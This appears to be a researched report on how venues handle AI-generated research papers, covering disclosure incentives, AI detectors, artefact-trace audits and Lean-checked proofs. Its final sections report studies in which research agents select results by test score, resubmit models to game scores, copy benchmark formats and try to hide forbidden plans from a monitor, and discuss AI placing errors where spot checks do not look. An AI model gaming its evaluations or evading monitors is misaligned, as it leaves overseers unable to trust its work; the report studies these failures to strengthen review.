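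The break-even rate is the disclosure penalty divided by the paper's original chance of acceptance. A penalty of one percentage point would lower it to 3.7%, and one that halved the author's chances would raise it to 50%. The venue can also lower the rate by punishing concealment more heavily. If it bars authors it catches from submitting the next year, when they would also have had a 27% chance of acceptance, concealment no longer benefits them once *q* exceeds 9.3%.

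In practice, venues may well fall short of these rates. ICLR said it would act at its 2026 conference only where an area chair or senior area chair had found concrete evidence, because detectors sometimes wrongly flag papers. This protects honest authors from false accusations, but it also means more authors who hide their AI use go uncaught. Kretschmer says authors who broke SODA's disclosure rule rarely faced discipline.

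Authors can benefit without lying. Li points out that ICLR's 2026 policy required disclosure only when an LLM had played a "significant" role, and NeurIPS had a similar condition. Authors decide for themselves what counts as significant. Someone whose agent ran half the experiments could mention "assistance with coding" and avoid most of the penalty, and a program chair would find it hard to call this misconduct.

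The calculation assumes that authors care only about getting published. Many will disclose because they think they should, and they will bear the penalty. At a conference with a fixed number of places, the place an honest author loses goes to somebody else, who may have used the same agent without disclosing it. If honest authors stop disclosing as a result, disclosure statements will also become less useful to editors and readers.

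Provenance-blind review removes this reason to conceal AI use if nobody who affects the decision sees the disclosure statement. Disclosure then doesn't reduce a paper's chance of acceptance, so the break-even rate is zero. If only the editor sees the statement, the reason is removed only as far as authors trust the editor not to mark the paper down. Authors may also worry about what colleagues or a hiring committee will think when they read the published statement, and blinding the reviewers doesn't address that worry.

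### What reviewers lose

Reviewers are owed fair treatment too. They usually work unpaid, and time they spend on one paper can't go to another. SODA 2027 received about 50% more submissions than it expected. Kretschmer suspects that LLM-produced papers account for the increase, since at least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were low-quality and AI-heavy. If the number of reviewers doesn't change, a 50% increase means that a reviewer who had planned to spend six hours on each paper now has four. This also harms other authors, whose papers get less review time.

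Somebody has to check what an AI produced, and this can take much longer than producing it. *The AI Scientist-v2* lists the time needed to verify AI output among the remaining challenges. Authors who submit without checking leave that work to reviewers. Kretschmer could reject six of his 12 without sending them to outside experts, but the other six were harder to recognise.

Accurate labels would have helped Kretschmer decide which papers to examine first. But the authors who waste the most reviewing time have little reason to label their work accurately. Even among well-intentioned authors, he found that few gave enough detail to be useful. He still thinks detailed disclosure must be part of the solution, though not all of it. But SODA already had a disclosure rule and the papers came in anyway, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure will help.

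The SODA submission that its authors had never read was an experiment on the referees. In their reply to the reviews, the authors admitted that they wanted to see whether an LLM-generated paper could get past human referees who did not know an LLM had generated it. They also planned to train the model on the referees' comments, presumably, as Kretschmer remarks, without the referees' consent. A referee who comments on a bad paper can usually hope that its author will learn something, but these referees were unknowingly helping to improve someone else's paper generator.

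### Consent without labels

In 2025, three companies, Sakana AI, Intology and Autoscience, said ICLR workshops had accepted papers generated by their systems. TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025) reports that Sakana AI told the conference's leaders beforehand and obtained the reviewers' consent. An ICLR spokesperson confirmed that Intology and Autoscience had not. Several academics criticised the two companies on social media for using peer review as publicity.

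All three companies wanted to know how reviewers would judge an AI-generated paper, and labelling the papers would have spoiled the test. But reviewers can agree to a blind test without knowing which papers are AI-generated. Sakana AI says it told its reviewers that they might receive such papers, and that an ethics board at the University of British Columbia had approved the study.

The experiments on authors' names used similar arrangements. Tomkins and colleagues adopted the rule "We will not lie to any participant in the experiment" and announced the experiment in the call for papers, because they decided that leaving out the announcement would come too close to lying. Huber and colleagues told people who had accepted the invitation that their review would be part of a scientific study, but not what the study was about. About 81% agreed to continue. Losing nearly a fifth of the volunteers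 is a real drawback, but it also shows that some people wanted the choice they were given.

A venue could do the same in ordinary review by telling all reviewers that some submissions may be AI-generated, without saying which. Reviewers would then have agreed in general terms to review such papers, and they would still score each paper without knowing whether it was one of them. But somebody who objects to reviewing AI-generated papers could avoid them only by refusing to review for the venue at all.

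The alternative is to mention AI use in the invitation, so that anyone who objects can decline that one paper. Judging by the reviewers who agreed to review Inoua's paper knowing it was his, those who accept may be more lenient than average, which would reduce the disclosure penalty. This would help a careful author whose paper a hostile reviewer would have rejected, but it would hurt readers if the people most likely to notice an agent's mistakes were also the most likely to decline.

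Some reviewers want to choose whether to review AI-written papers, whatever the venue tells them. In *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, Hullman and Siddiq (2026) invite colleagues to decline papers whose prose appears predominantly AI-generated. They argue that reviewers ordinarily assume authors have chosen their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them, and that heavily AI-generated prose gives reviewers less reason to assume this. Since expert judgement is scarce, reviewers may prefer to use theirs on papers where the authors' involvement is less in doubt.

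Hullman and Siddiq say that AI-written prose is an imperfect sign of the authors' involvement, and that looking for it is not a long-term solution. They don't want venues to accept or reject papers on this evidence alone, and they don't excuse reviewers who break their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to a detector. They also don't oppose AI in scientific writing. They hope the commitment will push venues to find better ways to assure reviewers, before a paper goes out for review, that somebody is accountable for it.

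Declining to review a paper is fairer to its author than accepting and marking it down for its prose. A volunteer doesn't owe anyone a review, and the editor can ask someone else. But an invitation often contains only a title and an abstract, so the decision may rest on a couple of hundred words. The chemist with the AI-translated paper could lose expert reviewers even though she stands behind every claim, while an author who had an agent do all the research and then rewrote the abstract by hand would lose none. If many experts declined such papers, authors who used AI for language might have to wait longer for reviews, or get them from people who know less about the subject.

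### Has a human read the paper?

The concern behind the commitment is accountability, and a venue can address much of it without telling reviewers how the authors used AI. All ten organisations in Li's sample hold human authors fully responsible for what they submit. This rule lets a journal decide whom to blame when something goes wrong, but it does not assure a reviewer that anyone has read the paper.

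A venue could ask for that assurance directly by requiring every submission to include a signed statement that at least one named author has read the whole paper, checked its claims and can answer questions about them. Double-anonymous venues could withhold the name from reviewers. Authors would sign the same statement whether they used no AI or a lot, so reviewers could learn nothing about provenance from it and would have no reason to mark the paper down. The chemist could sign it truthfully. The people who tested SODA's referees would have had to lie to sign it, and a lie is easier to punish than a vague answer to a question about AI use.

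Signing takes no effort, so dishonest authors might sign too. Some would get away with it, as some now do with AI-use statements. But an honest author has no reason to avoid signing, because the signature doesn't lower the paper's chances. Reviewers could also test the signature by asking the authors to explain a step in the argument, though the authors could have an AI write the reply.

Fully AI-generated papers need different treatment if no human is willing to sign them. Nobody has agreed to defend their claims, so reviewing one is a different job from the usual one, and reviewers should know this before they accept it. A venue might reasonably decide not to send such papers to volunteers at all. This would exclude some correct results, but anyone who thought a result was correct could check it and sign the paper.

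A signature means less when the person signing doesn't understand the research well enough to judge it. Someone might read one of OpenAI's AI-authored proofs line by line, find no mistake and sign in good faith, without being able to tell a sound step from one that only looks sound. Reviewers would then know whom to ask about the proof, but would have little more reason to believe it.

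## Can AI provenance be hidden or established reliably?

A venue can delete the AI-use statement from the reviewer's copy for provenance-blind review, or leave it in for source-labelled review. Neither step determines what reviewers believe. They may guess from the writing how the authors produced the paper if they see no statement, and any statement they do see may be false or incomplete.

### How well reviewers guess

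The physics proposals that Liu and colleagues collected give some idea of how well scientists can tell AI writing from human writing. On average, the four human reviewers recognised 79% of the AI-written proposals and 72% of the human-written ones, but individual accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. The two frontier models made no mistakes, while a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised every human-written proposal but only 67% of the AI-written ones.

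Liu and colleagues had tried to make guessing difficult. All the proposals followed the same template, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar of the human ones so that typing errors would not give them away. But nobody had edited the AI proposals, which came from a single prompt to mid-2025 models. An author who carefully revises an AI draft would probably be harder to catch.

The scientists suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", cited nothing or gave its timeline in round numbers. They judged a proposal to be human-written if it cited particular papers by author and year, used odd jargon such as "blobs", or mentioned a project that pointed to a particular institute. They often read the same feature in opposite ways, and one guessed "AI" because they had "already selected two humans". Some of the signs of human authorship also hint at who the author is. Double-anonymous venues have authors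 disguise references to their own work and institute, which may remove some of the evidence that would protect a human author from suspicion.

Three-quarters of the proposals in the study came from AI, so a guess of "AI" was right about 89% of the time. If reviewers were equally good at telling AI from human work at a venue where only 10 of 100 papers are AI-written, they would correctly suspect about 8 of those. They would also wrongly suspect about 25 of the 90 human-written papers, so about three-quarters of their suspicions would be mistaken.

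### Why a silent guess can be worse than a statement

With accurate statements, reviewers would have doubted only the ten AI-written papers. The guesses cast doubt on 33 papers and miss two of the ten. Unlike a good statement, a guess also can't distinguish the chemist who had AI translate her paper from an author who had AI run the experiments.

The chemist also can't reply to a suspicion she never hears about. A reviewer who suspects AI use may write only that the paper lacks depth, and neither the chemist nor the editor will know that the criticism began as a guess about AI.

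The harm depends on reviewers acting on their suspicions. In Liu and colleagues' study they apparently did not, since the two kinds of proposal received almost the same average score. Authors who relied heavily on AI may prefer to leave reviewers guessing, because some of these authors will escape notice. Human authors whose prose resembles a chatbot's lose the most when reviewers aren't told whether AI was used.

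Reviewers who are confident in their guesses also want someone to act on them. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger, December 2026) describes three manuscripts that reputable journals had asked Munger to review in the previous two months. He judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required disclosure of AI use, but he thought the disclosures were all missing or incomplete. The editors told him that he could mention his concerns in a critical review but that they would not act, in some cases because their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement.

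Munger's only evidence is his own judgment, and he may well be right about all three. But only the editors could check, by asking the authors. Their answer left him nowhere to raise his suspicion except in the review, which is the worst place for it at a venue where AI use is not supposed to affect the score.

### What authors leave out

Few journal authors disclose AI use, although disclosure looks attractive when guesses are this unreliable. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025; published in *PNAS* in February 2026), He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. The share rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI writing for every one that disclosed it.

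He and Bu estimated AI use from the frequency of adjectives in large groups of abstracts. This method cannot identify individual papers that used AI, or distinguish using AI to polish a paper from using it to draft one. Some authors who disclosed nothing may therefore have used AI only in ways their journal did not require them to report. He and Bu also looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, so they would have missed any in a cover letter or submission form, although few journals ask for them there.

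These problems could change the ratio a good deal, but a missing statement should still barely change a reviewer's estimate of whether a paper was written with AI. With a ratio of 40 to 1 and a disclosure rate of 0.43%, roughly 17% of papers in early 2025 had signs of AI writing. The figure is still about 17% among papers without a statement, because so few authors disclosed AI use. If the true ratio were 10 to 1, the figure would be 4.3% among all papers and 3.9% among those without a statement.

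About 70% of the 5,114 journals in the wider sample had a policy on AI, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. AI writing spread just as fast in those journals as in the rest. Bradford's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* quotes an outside commentator, Glynn, who blames vague rules such as exemptions for "light editing", which has no clear boundary. Glynn does not think the findings justify detection software. Authors also conceal AI use because they fear a penalty, and some pay for help hiding it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), by the owner of a company that sells services to authors, reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

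Disclosure is far more common at machine-learning conferences. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosure statements in 64% of the 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Of these statements, 96.5% mention editing and 16.1% mention code, but only 2.1% mention generating synthetic data. Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists, who rated synthetic data as the use that most needed disclosing and put editing near the bottom. The disclosure statements alone can't show whether authors seldom generate data with AI or seldom admit it.

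Ninety-five submissions with no authors in common included the same statement, word for word, that an LLM had polished the language and had no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Pangram flagged the statement as AI-generated, and a paragraph that a chatbot supplied to 95 unrelated teams is poor evidence of what any one team did. The statement could still be true of all 95 papers, since polishing is the most common use.

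Some authors disclosed even though they had apparently used little AI. Pangram classified 61% of the ICLR 2026 submissions as mostly human-written. If its count and Mohapatra and Pruthi's cover the same papers, at least a quarter of all submissions were mostly human-written and still included a disclosure statement. Leysen and colleagues note that ICLR made the disclosure section mandatory for 2027. That should reduce the number of papers without a statement, but chairs still can't directly check what authors write in it.

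### A conference that used a detector

The chairs of the NeurIPS 2026 position paper track decided they could not rely on what authors declared. Position papers argue for a view, and the chairs saw little benefit in having AI write them. Their rule let authors use AI in the research, but people had to write the paper and could use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

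NeurIPS then ran the submissions through Pangram. A paper's score is the share of its windows of text that the detector flags. The chairs were surprised that 28.2% of the papers scored 100%. The default windows are 250 to 350 words long, so a short AI passage could cause the detector to flag a lot of human text around it. The chairs therefore repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

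The chairs tested the detector, Pangram, in three ways. With the shorter windows, ten position papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored at least 70%, though only seven reached 90%. Next, the chairs took one passage from each of ten papers published in 2022 and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace it in a dozen ways. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of the permissible ones. Finally, they ran Pangram at its default setting on 159 papers from a similar conference, FAccT, published in 2022 before ChatGPT existed, and none scored 50% or more.

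The last test is the most reassuring. It found no errors in 159 papers, which implies a true error rate of at most about 1.9% at the 95% confidence level, and the chairs also cite audits that put the rate below 0.1%. The test on edited passages, which mattered most to authors who had used AI only as the rule allowed, is much weaker. With ten passages, finding no errors for a given kind of edit is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%.

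The chairs then acted on 301 papers.

| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had submitted several solo papers, at least one of them above this threshold, or had another paper desk-rejected | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

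The 178 rejected papers were 18.4% of submissions, and their authors ordinarily could not appeal. The published figures are not fully consistent. If 12.7% of papers scored at least 90%, that group should contain about 123 papers instead of 77, and NeurIPS does not explain the difference.

For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to prove that they had followed the rule. They needed an online version history containing a draft from before the AI edits, one from just after the largest AI edit, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked the result. NeurIPS does not seem to have published how many authors did this, so outsiders cannot tell how often the detector's weaker verdicts held up.

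### Objections to the NeurIPS procedure

An honest author could have failed this test, because the policy that the chairs reproduce did not tell authors to keep a version history. Someone who wrote in a single offline file would have had none to show, unless the chairs accepted some equivalent. The chairs answer that careful and careless users of AI are often indistinguishable from outside, and that those who use it extensively should have the burden of documenting their work. That is fair to people who knew they were using AI extensively, but less fair to someone who used none and was falsely flagged.

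The second row of the table has a different problem, because two flags on the same author's papers may share a cause, so the second may not corroborate the first. If a detector misclassifies someone's natural style as AI text, it will probably do so in every paper they write. That person's co-author could then lose the chance to appeal because of a manuscript they had never seen.

The procedure rewarded disclosure in one respect. With the shorter windows, 62.3% of submissions, or about 600 papers, scored at least 50%. About 300 of these faced no action, apparently because they scored below 80% and their authors had declared some use of AI. A paper that scored 60% was removed from consideration if its author had denied using AI, but not if the author had declared it. This reverses the usual penalty for disclosure, and it was possible only because the chairs had some evidence to compare with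 the declaration.

Munger would like journals to run every article through the AI detector Pangram, but his colleague Drew Dimmery fears that journal bureaucracies would keep using it long after it had stopped working well. They agree that editors should reject badly written papers for being badly written, which requires no detector. This avoids accusing human authors with unusual styles of dishonesty, but it doesn't catch well-written papers that rely on undisclosed AI experiments.

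### Why the same flag can mean different things

Even an excellent detector produces flags whose reliability depends on how many papers are AI-written to begin with. Take an invented detector that catches 95% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, and let *b* be the share of submissions that are AI-written. The chance that a flagged paper really is AI-written is

P(AI | flag) = 0.95*b* / (0.95*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*)).

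| Of 1,000 papers | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 are AI-written | 190 | 8 | 96% |
| 20 are AI-written | 19 | About 10 | 66% |

The number of wrongly accused authors hardly changes between the two rows, but their share of the accused rises from 4% to about a third. A ban can therefore weaken the evidence used to enforce it. If a venue's first year of rejections persuades most people to stop submitting AI-written papers, the same score will be much weaker evidence in the second year, and a chair who still trusts the flags as much as before will reject too many papers.

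The authors who remain may also be the hardest to catch. Suppose 15 of the 20 AI-written papers in the second row were run through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors miss it. The detector now finds about 5 AI-written papers and still flags about 10 human-written ones, so about two-thirds of its accusations are false.

The 1% is uncertain because it depends on what the human authors did. If all 980 had used AI to polish their prose, and the detector erred as often as Pangram did on AI-polished reviews (about 3%), it would raise about 29 false flags alongside the 19 correct ones.

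Detectors have improved. In 2023, according to *America Has a Pangram Problem*, ZeroGPT labeled the US Constitution AI-written, and OpenAI withdrew its own detector because it was so inaccurate. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) reports an independent audit of four newer detectors. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers suggest that an institution first choose the largest share of human writing it is willing to see flagged as AI, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that limit. Only Pangram met their standard on text from all four AI models they tried. They expect performance to vary as models and humanizers change, and recommend regular audits.

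A cap of this kind limits how many innocent authors a venue accuses. With a false-positive rate of 0.5% instead of 1%, the second row would have about 5 false flags, and 79% of its flags would be correct if the detector still caught as much. A venue would still have to estimate its own base rate to know how far to trust a flag.

### What a venue can do about it

A venue that hides AI use from reviewers has to plan for them guessing. It can tell them that every author has filed a statement about AI use and that an editor has read it, which gives a suspicious reviewer less reason to investigate. It can also add a box to the review form where reviewers report suspicions about AI to the editor alone, and ask them to keep those suspicions out of the score. An editor who knows that the chemist used AI only for translation can then recognise a mistaken guess and read the rest of that review more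 cautiously. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers can set their suspicions aside. AI reviewers are harder to blind, given how well the frontier models guessed.

A venue that wants informed reviewers needs a disclosure requirement that authors can't meet with a stock paragraph. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template in which authors say which of several named tasks they gave to AI, which they did not, and how they checked the output. An author who wanted to hide that an agent had invented the hypotheses would then have to deny it, whereas today they can mention help with grammar and omit the rest. Mohapatra and Pruthi would still hide statements about language help during review, because an author who reports using AI for translation may reveal that English is not their first language.

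Such a venue can use a detector to decide which authors to question, but it should not give reviewers the score in place of information about provenance, since a detector measures only the wording. The venue should also warn reviewers not to assume that a paper without a statement is free of AI, because otherwise they will doubt only the work of authors who honestly disclosed using it.

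## Can provenance decide how a paper is checked instead of how it is scored?

An editor with an honest AI-use statement can use it to plan how somebody checks the paper, and let the score depend on what the checks turn up. This is provenance-aware verification. Each kind of AI use triggers particular checks that the venue has named in advance, for example:

- If an agent ran the experiments, somebody counts the runs in its logs and compares the numbers in the paper with the raw output.
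- If AI wrote the analysis code, somebody reruns it and looks for overlap between the training data and the test data.
- If a language model supplied the central idea, somebody searches for earlier papers with the same method.
- If AI only translated or polished the text, nobody does anything extra.

The chemist who had AI translate her paper would face no additional checks. The second check would have exposed the overlapping data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper.

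An agent-run paper that passes its checks gets the score it would have received without the label. This makes scores slightly less accurate, since even after a deep review an AI-generated paper may be somewhat less likely to be sound than a human-led one. The loss shrinks as the checks improve, because knowing the paper's provenance then adds less information. The checks also have to be specific. A reviewer told to "look carefully at the code" may only come away with a lower opinion of the paper, but one told to compare every number in the main table with the log has to report whether they match.

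### A deployment with its files open

In one large trial, reviewers knew that every paper was AI-generated and could inspect how the system had produced it. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, built by Analemma, which chooses a research question about AI, plans and runs the experiments, and writes the paper without human help. Its first public run produced 166 papers in 417 hours and cost about $186,000, or $1,120 a paper. As it worked, the system saved its proposals, code, logs, raw results and drafts in a public repository, creating a record known as an artefact trace.

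Volunteers then wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 of the papers. They scored each paper on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. Analemma told them not to mark a paper down for being short, and to treat a well-motivated hypothesis that turned out to be false as a real contribution. It also dropped the usual assumption that authors act in good faith, and required reviewers to compare each paper's claims with its code, logs and raw outputs and look for eight kinds of failure.

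| Failure | Example | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews that recorded a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | Leaving out unfavourable runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers in the abstract and the table | 37 | 19 |
| Empty or confused language | Confident claims with no evidence behind them | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | The paper describes one model and the code runs another | 22 | 20 |
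| Fabricated results | Numbers that contradict the logs or appear in no file | 21 | 16 |
| Invented citations | A reference to a paper that does not exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | A proof with an unjustified step | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | Presenting an established result as new | 5 | 1 |

One review can appear in several rows. Reviewers had to distinguish a violation, such as fabrication or hidden manipulation, from an ordinary weakness. A reference with garbled author names was not a violation if the cited paper existed.

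The ratings were low, with a mean of 3.17. Only 17.7% of reviews reached 6, and none went higher. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. Reviewers recorded violations in 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%).

Violations explain only a small part of the low scores. Only one of the 47 reviews that recorded a violation gave the paper a 6, but 186 of the 235 reviews that recorded none also scored the paper below 6. Reviewers criticised the experiments in 92.9% of all reviews, most often for covering too few datasets or for results that seemed unlikely to hold in other settings. A reader could notice many of these weaknesses without opening a log. It is also unclear how much the violations lowered the ratings, since reviewers may have searched harder for violations in papers they already disliked.

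### What a comparison group would have added

The same reviewers did not audit human-written papers with equally complete files, so we can't tell whether 27.9% is high. The data also can't support Tang and colleagues' claim that their audit reliably surfaces the failures that distinguish AI-generated papers from human-written ones, because they had no human-written papers and planted no known errors from which to work out how many the reviewers missed.

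Every reviewer also knew the papers were AI-generated. That knowledge may have lowered the mean score of 3.17, or the mean may be too generous, since people who volunteer to review AI-generated papers could be unusually open to them. Two of the named reviewers had helped develop the system. To separate these influences, some reviewers would have to score the papers without the label and others without the files.

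The audit's results also seem to have depended heavily on who carried it out. Reviewers recorded a violation in one review out of six. At that rate, about 23 papers would have had a violation if reviewers of the same paper had always agreed, and about 42 if each reviewer had recorded violations at random. The actual number was 39, much closer to the random figure. This calculation is rough because it assumes that papers with one reviewer were similar to papers with three, and some reviewers may have looked at the citations while others read the logs. Still, a journal that asked one person to look for eight kinds of failure would probably miss many of them.

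One of the better papers shows the same problem. It received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and one reviewer raised integrity concerns about its artefact trace. Analemma later posted the paper as a preprint, with the results unchanged, after running its own minimal integrity check. The report does not explain how the concern was resolved. A venue that orders a check should also decide who settles disputes about the findings.

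### What logs and code reveal

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) measured how much an artefact trace helps someone find faults. They first studied how two research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, go wrong. To ensure the task was not in the agents' training data, they invented a puzzle in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes.

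One experiment tested how the agents choose which result to report. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to develop a method on training and validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took sets of five candidate results, ranked from best to worst on every kind of data, and reversed the test scores so that the worst candidate had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never selected the worst candidate with the original scores, but did so in 49% of trials with the reversed ones. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. If a paper reports only the selected result, a reader can't tell that the agent picked it for its test score. Both agents also sometimes tested a method on part of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in the paper.

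Luo and colleagues then collected 200 AI-generated projects for each of four faults, half of them with the fault and half without. They asked an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify which projects had the fault. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaking test data into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
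| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The AI auditor did no better than chance when it had only the paper. Human specialists or newer models might do better. Luo and colleagues also planted some of the faults, because the agents rarely or never produced them unprompted, and planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

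Even with the files, the auditor reported a fault in 30% of the projects that didn't have it. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers at some venue have a serious fault. An auditor with these error rates would flag about 8 of them and 27 of the other 90. That evidence is too weak to justify rejecting a paper. But the venue could have people examine the 35 flagged papers instead of all 100, and would miss only about two faulty ones.

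Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the complete logs and code for any research that an AI system carried out autonomously. But a dishonest author could edit both to hide a fault. Luo and colleagues themselves edited code to plant leaked data, then changed the logs to match. Venues should therefore prefer records that the author cannot easily rewrite, such as files deposited with a third party during the work.

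Logs also make provenance-blind review difficult, because anyone who opens an agent's logs learns that an agent did the work. The reviewers of the FARS papers both audited and scored them, so the label could affect their scores directly. A journal could separate the two jobs by having an editor or a paid checker open the files. The reviewers scoring the paper would then learn only whether the numbers in the main table match the raw output.

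### When a computer checks the proof

Machine-checked proof is the extreme case of verification that doesn't depend on trusting an author. Lean is a programming language in which somebody can state a theorem and write out its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. If the proof passes, the theorem as stated in Lean follows from its assumptions, whether a professor or a chatbot wrote the proof.

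The mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 show how much a paper's provenance can settle about how to check it. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken a central argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most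 of the results to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some of the proofs without Lean verification will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A referee has to read those proofs, and knowing their provenance can help the referee decide where to look. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that AI systems sometimes cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. A referee who knows that an AI wrote the proof can look up each cited theorem and redo the dullest calculation, which a tired reader would otherwise be most tempted to skip.

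When a proof passes in Lean, a referee must still check that the Lean statement means what the paper claims. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind has some useful property, but a mistake in the Lean definition means that no network fits it. The statement is then trivially true because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. The referee must also check that the proof does not assume the hard part as an unproved axiom. Both checks require a specialist, but they take far less time than reading a hundred pages of argument.

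Lean also can't establish that a result is new. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a worse case from 2025, in which OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems when it had only found solutions in the existing literature. AI use should therefore trigger a search for earlier work even when the proof is certain. Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study suggests much the same for experimental ideas.

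People should also judge whether a result matters. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

Some papers make claims about the AI as well as the mathematics, so the referee has to check their provenance too. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not release the prompts. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland says that claims like this should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and other people can replicate the results. A paper about what the model can do would be misleading if it reported one successful attempt and left out forty-nine failed ones, even though the failures don't affect whether the theorem is true.

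### When the author may have a stake in the result

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, and checking is particularly hard when errors might favour the AI system that made them. The clearest example is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Developers may use its results to decide how to train, restrict or deploy the system that did the research, or its successor. If that system has aims of its own, it might work carefully except where a mistake would serve those aims.

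Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that, even without sabotage, AI-produced alignment research may contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice. Many alignment research tasks involve vague questions where a wrong answer can look convincing. These errors could make developers confident that a system is safe when it isn't.

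Spot checks are much less effective against errors that aren't random. Suppose a project has 100 files, five of them contain an error, and a reviewer opens 20. If either the errors or the reviewer's choices are random, the reviewer has a 68% chance of opening at least one bad file. If the reviewer always opens the same 20, and the AI system has learned to put its errors elsewhere, the chance is zero. Choosing files at random brings the chance back to 68%, but it doesn't help with an error that looks correct even when the reviewer opens the file.

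Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built many checks into AI-produced alignment research. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small language models out of ten bad behaviours, including deception and flattery. They proposed 1,601 methods in all. Each method went through several steps:

1. Before training, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method. The system then froze the text, so the agent could not change the story to fit the results.
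2. One monitor read the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. Another rejected the method if the code differed materially from the description or if the description left out something essential.
3. A separate program scored the trained model and refused to score any code that the monitor had not approved. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.
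4. The operating system kept the data for one further benchmark out of the agents' reach. Chen and colleagues also ran behavioural audits, simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, and used no audit result to choose between methods.
5. After each run, an AI model scanned the full record, including the agent's reasoning, for cheating.

The scan led Chen and colleagues to exclude 39 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score through random variation. In 10, it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in 8, it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the excluded methods was among those Chen and colleagues reported as best.

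A journal could not have found most of this in the finished paper. It also couldn't add the first check afterwards, because the description has to be frozen before the results are in. At best, a journal can tell authors in advance that it will expect such records from agent-run research.

The 2.4% includes only the cases the scan caught. The agents, the monitor and the model that confirmed each case of cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may well share blind spots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that the results may not carry over to research without good benchmarks, the kind of research that worries Bowkis and colleagues. The agents also stood to gain only a higher place on a leaderboard.

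In another experiment, the agent, Claude Sonnet 5, designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a model from its own developer. The resulting model scored 65% on the behavioural audit, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This time the agent was optimising for the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check on the experiment where the agent had the most obvious stake.

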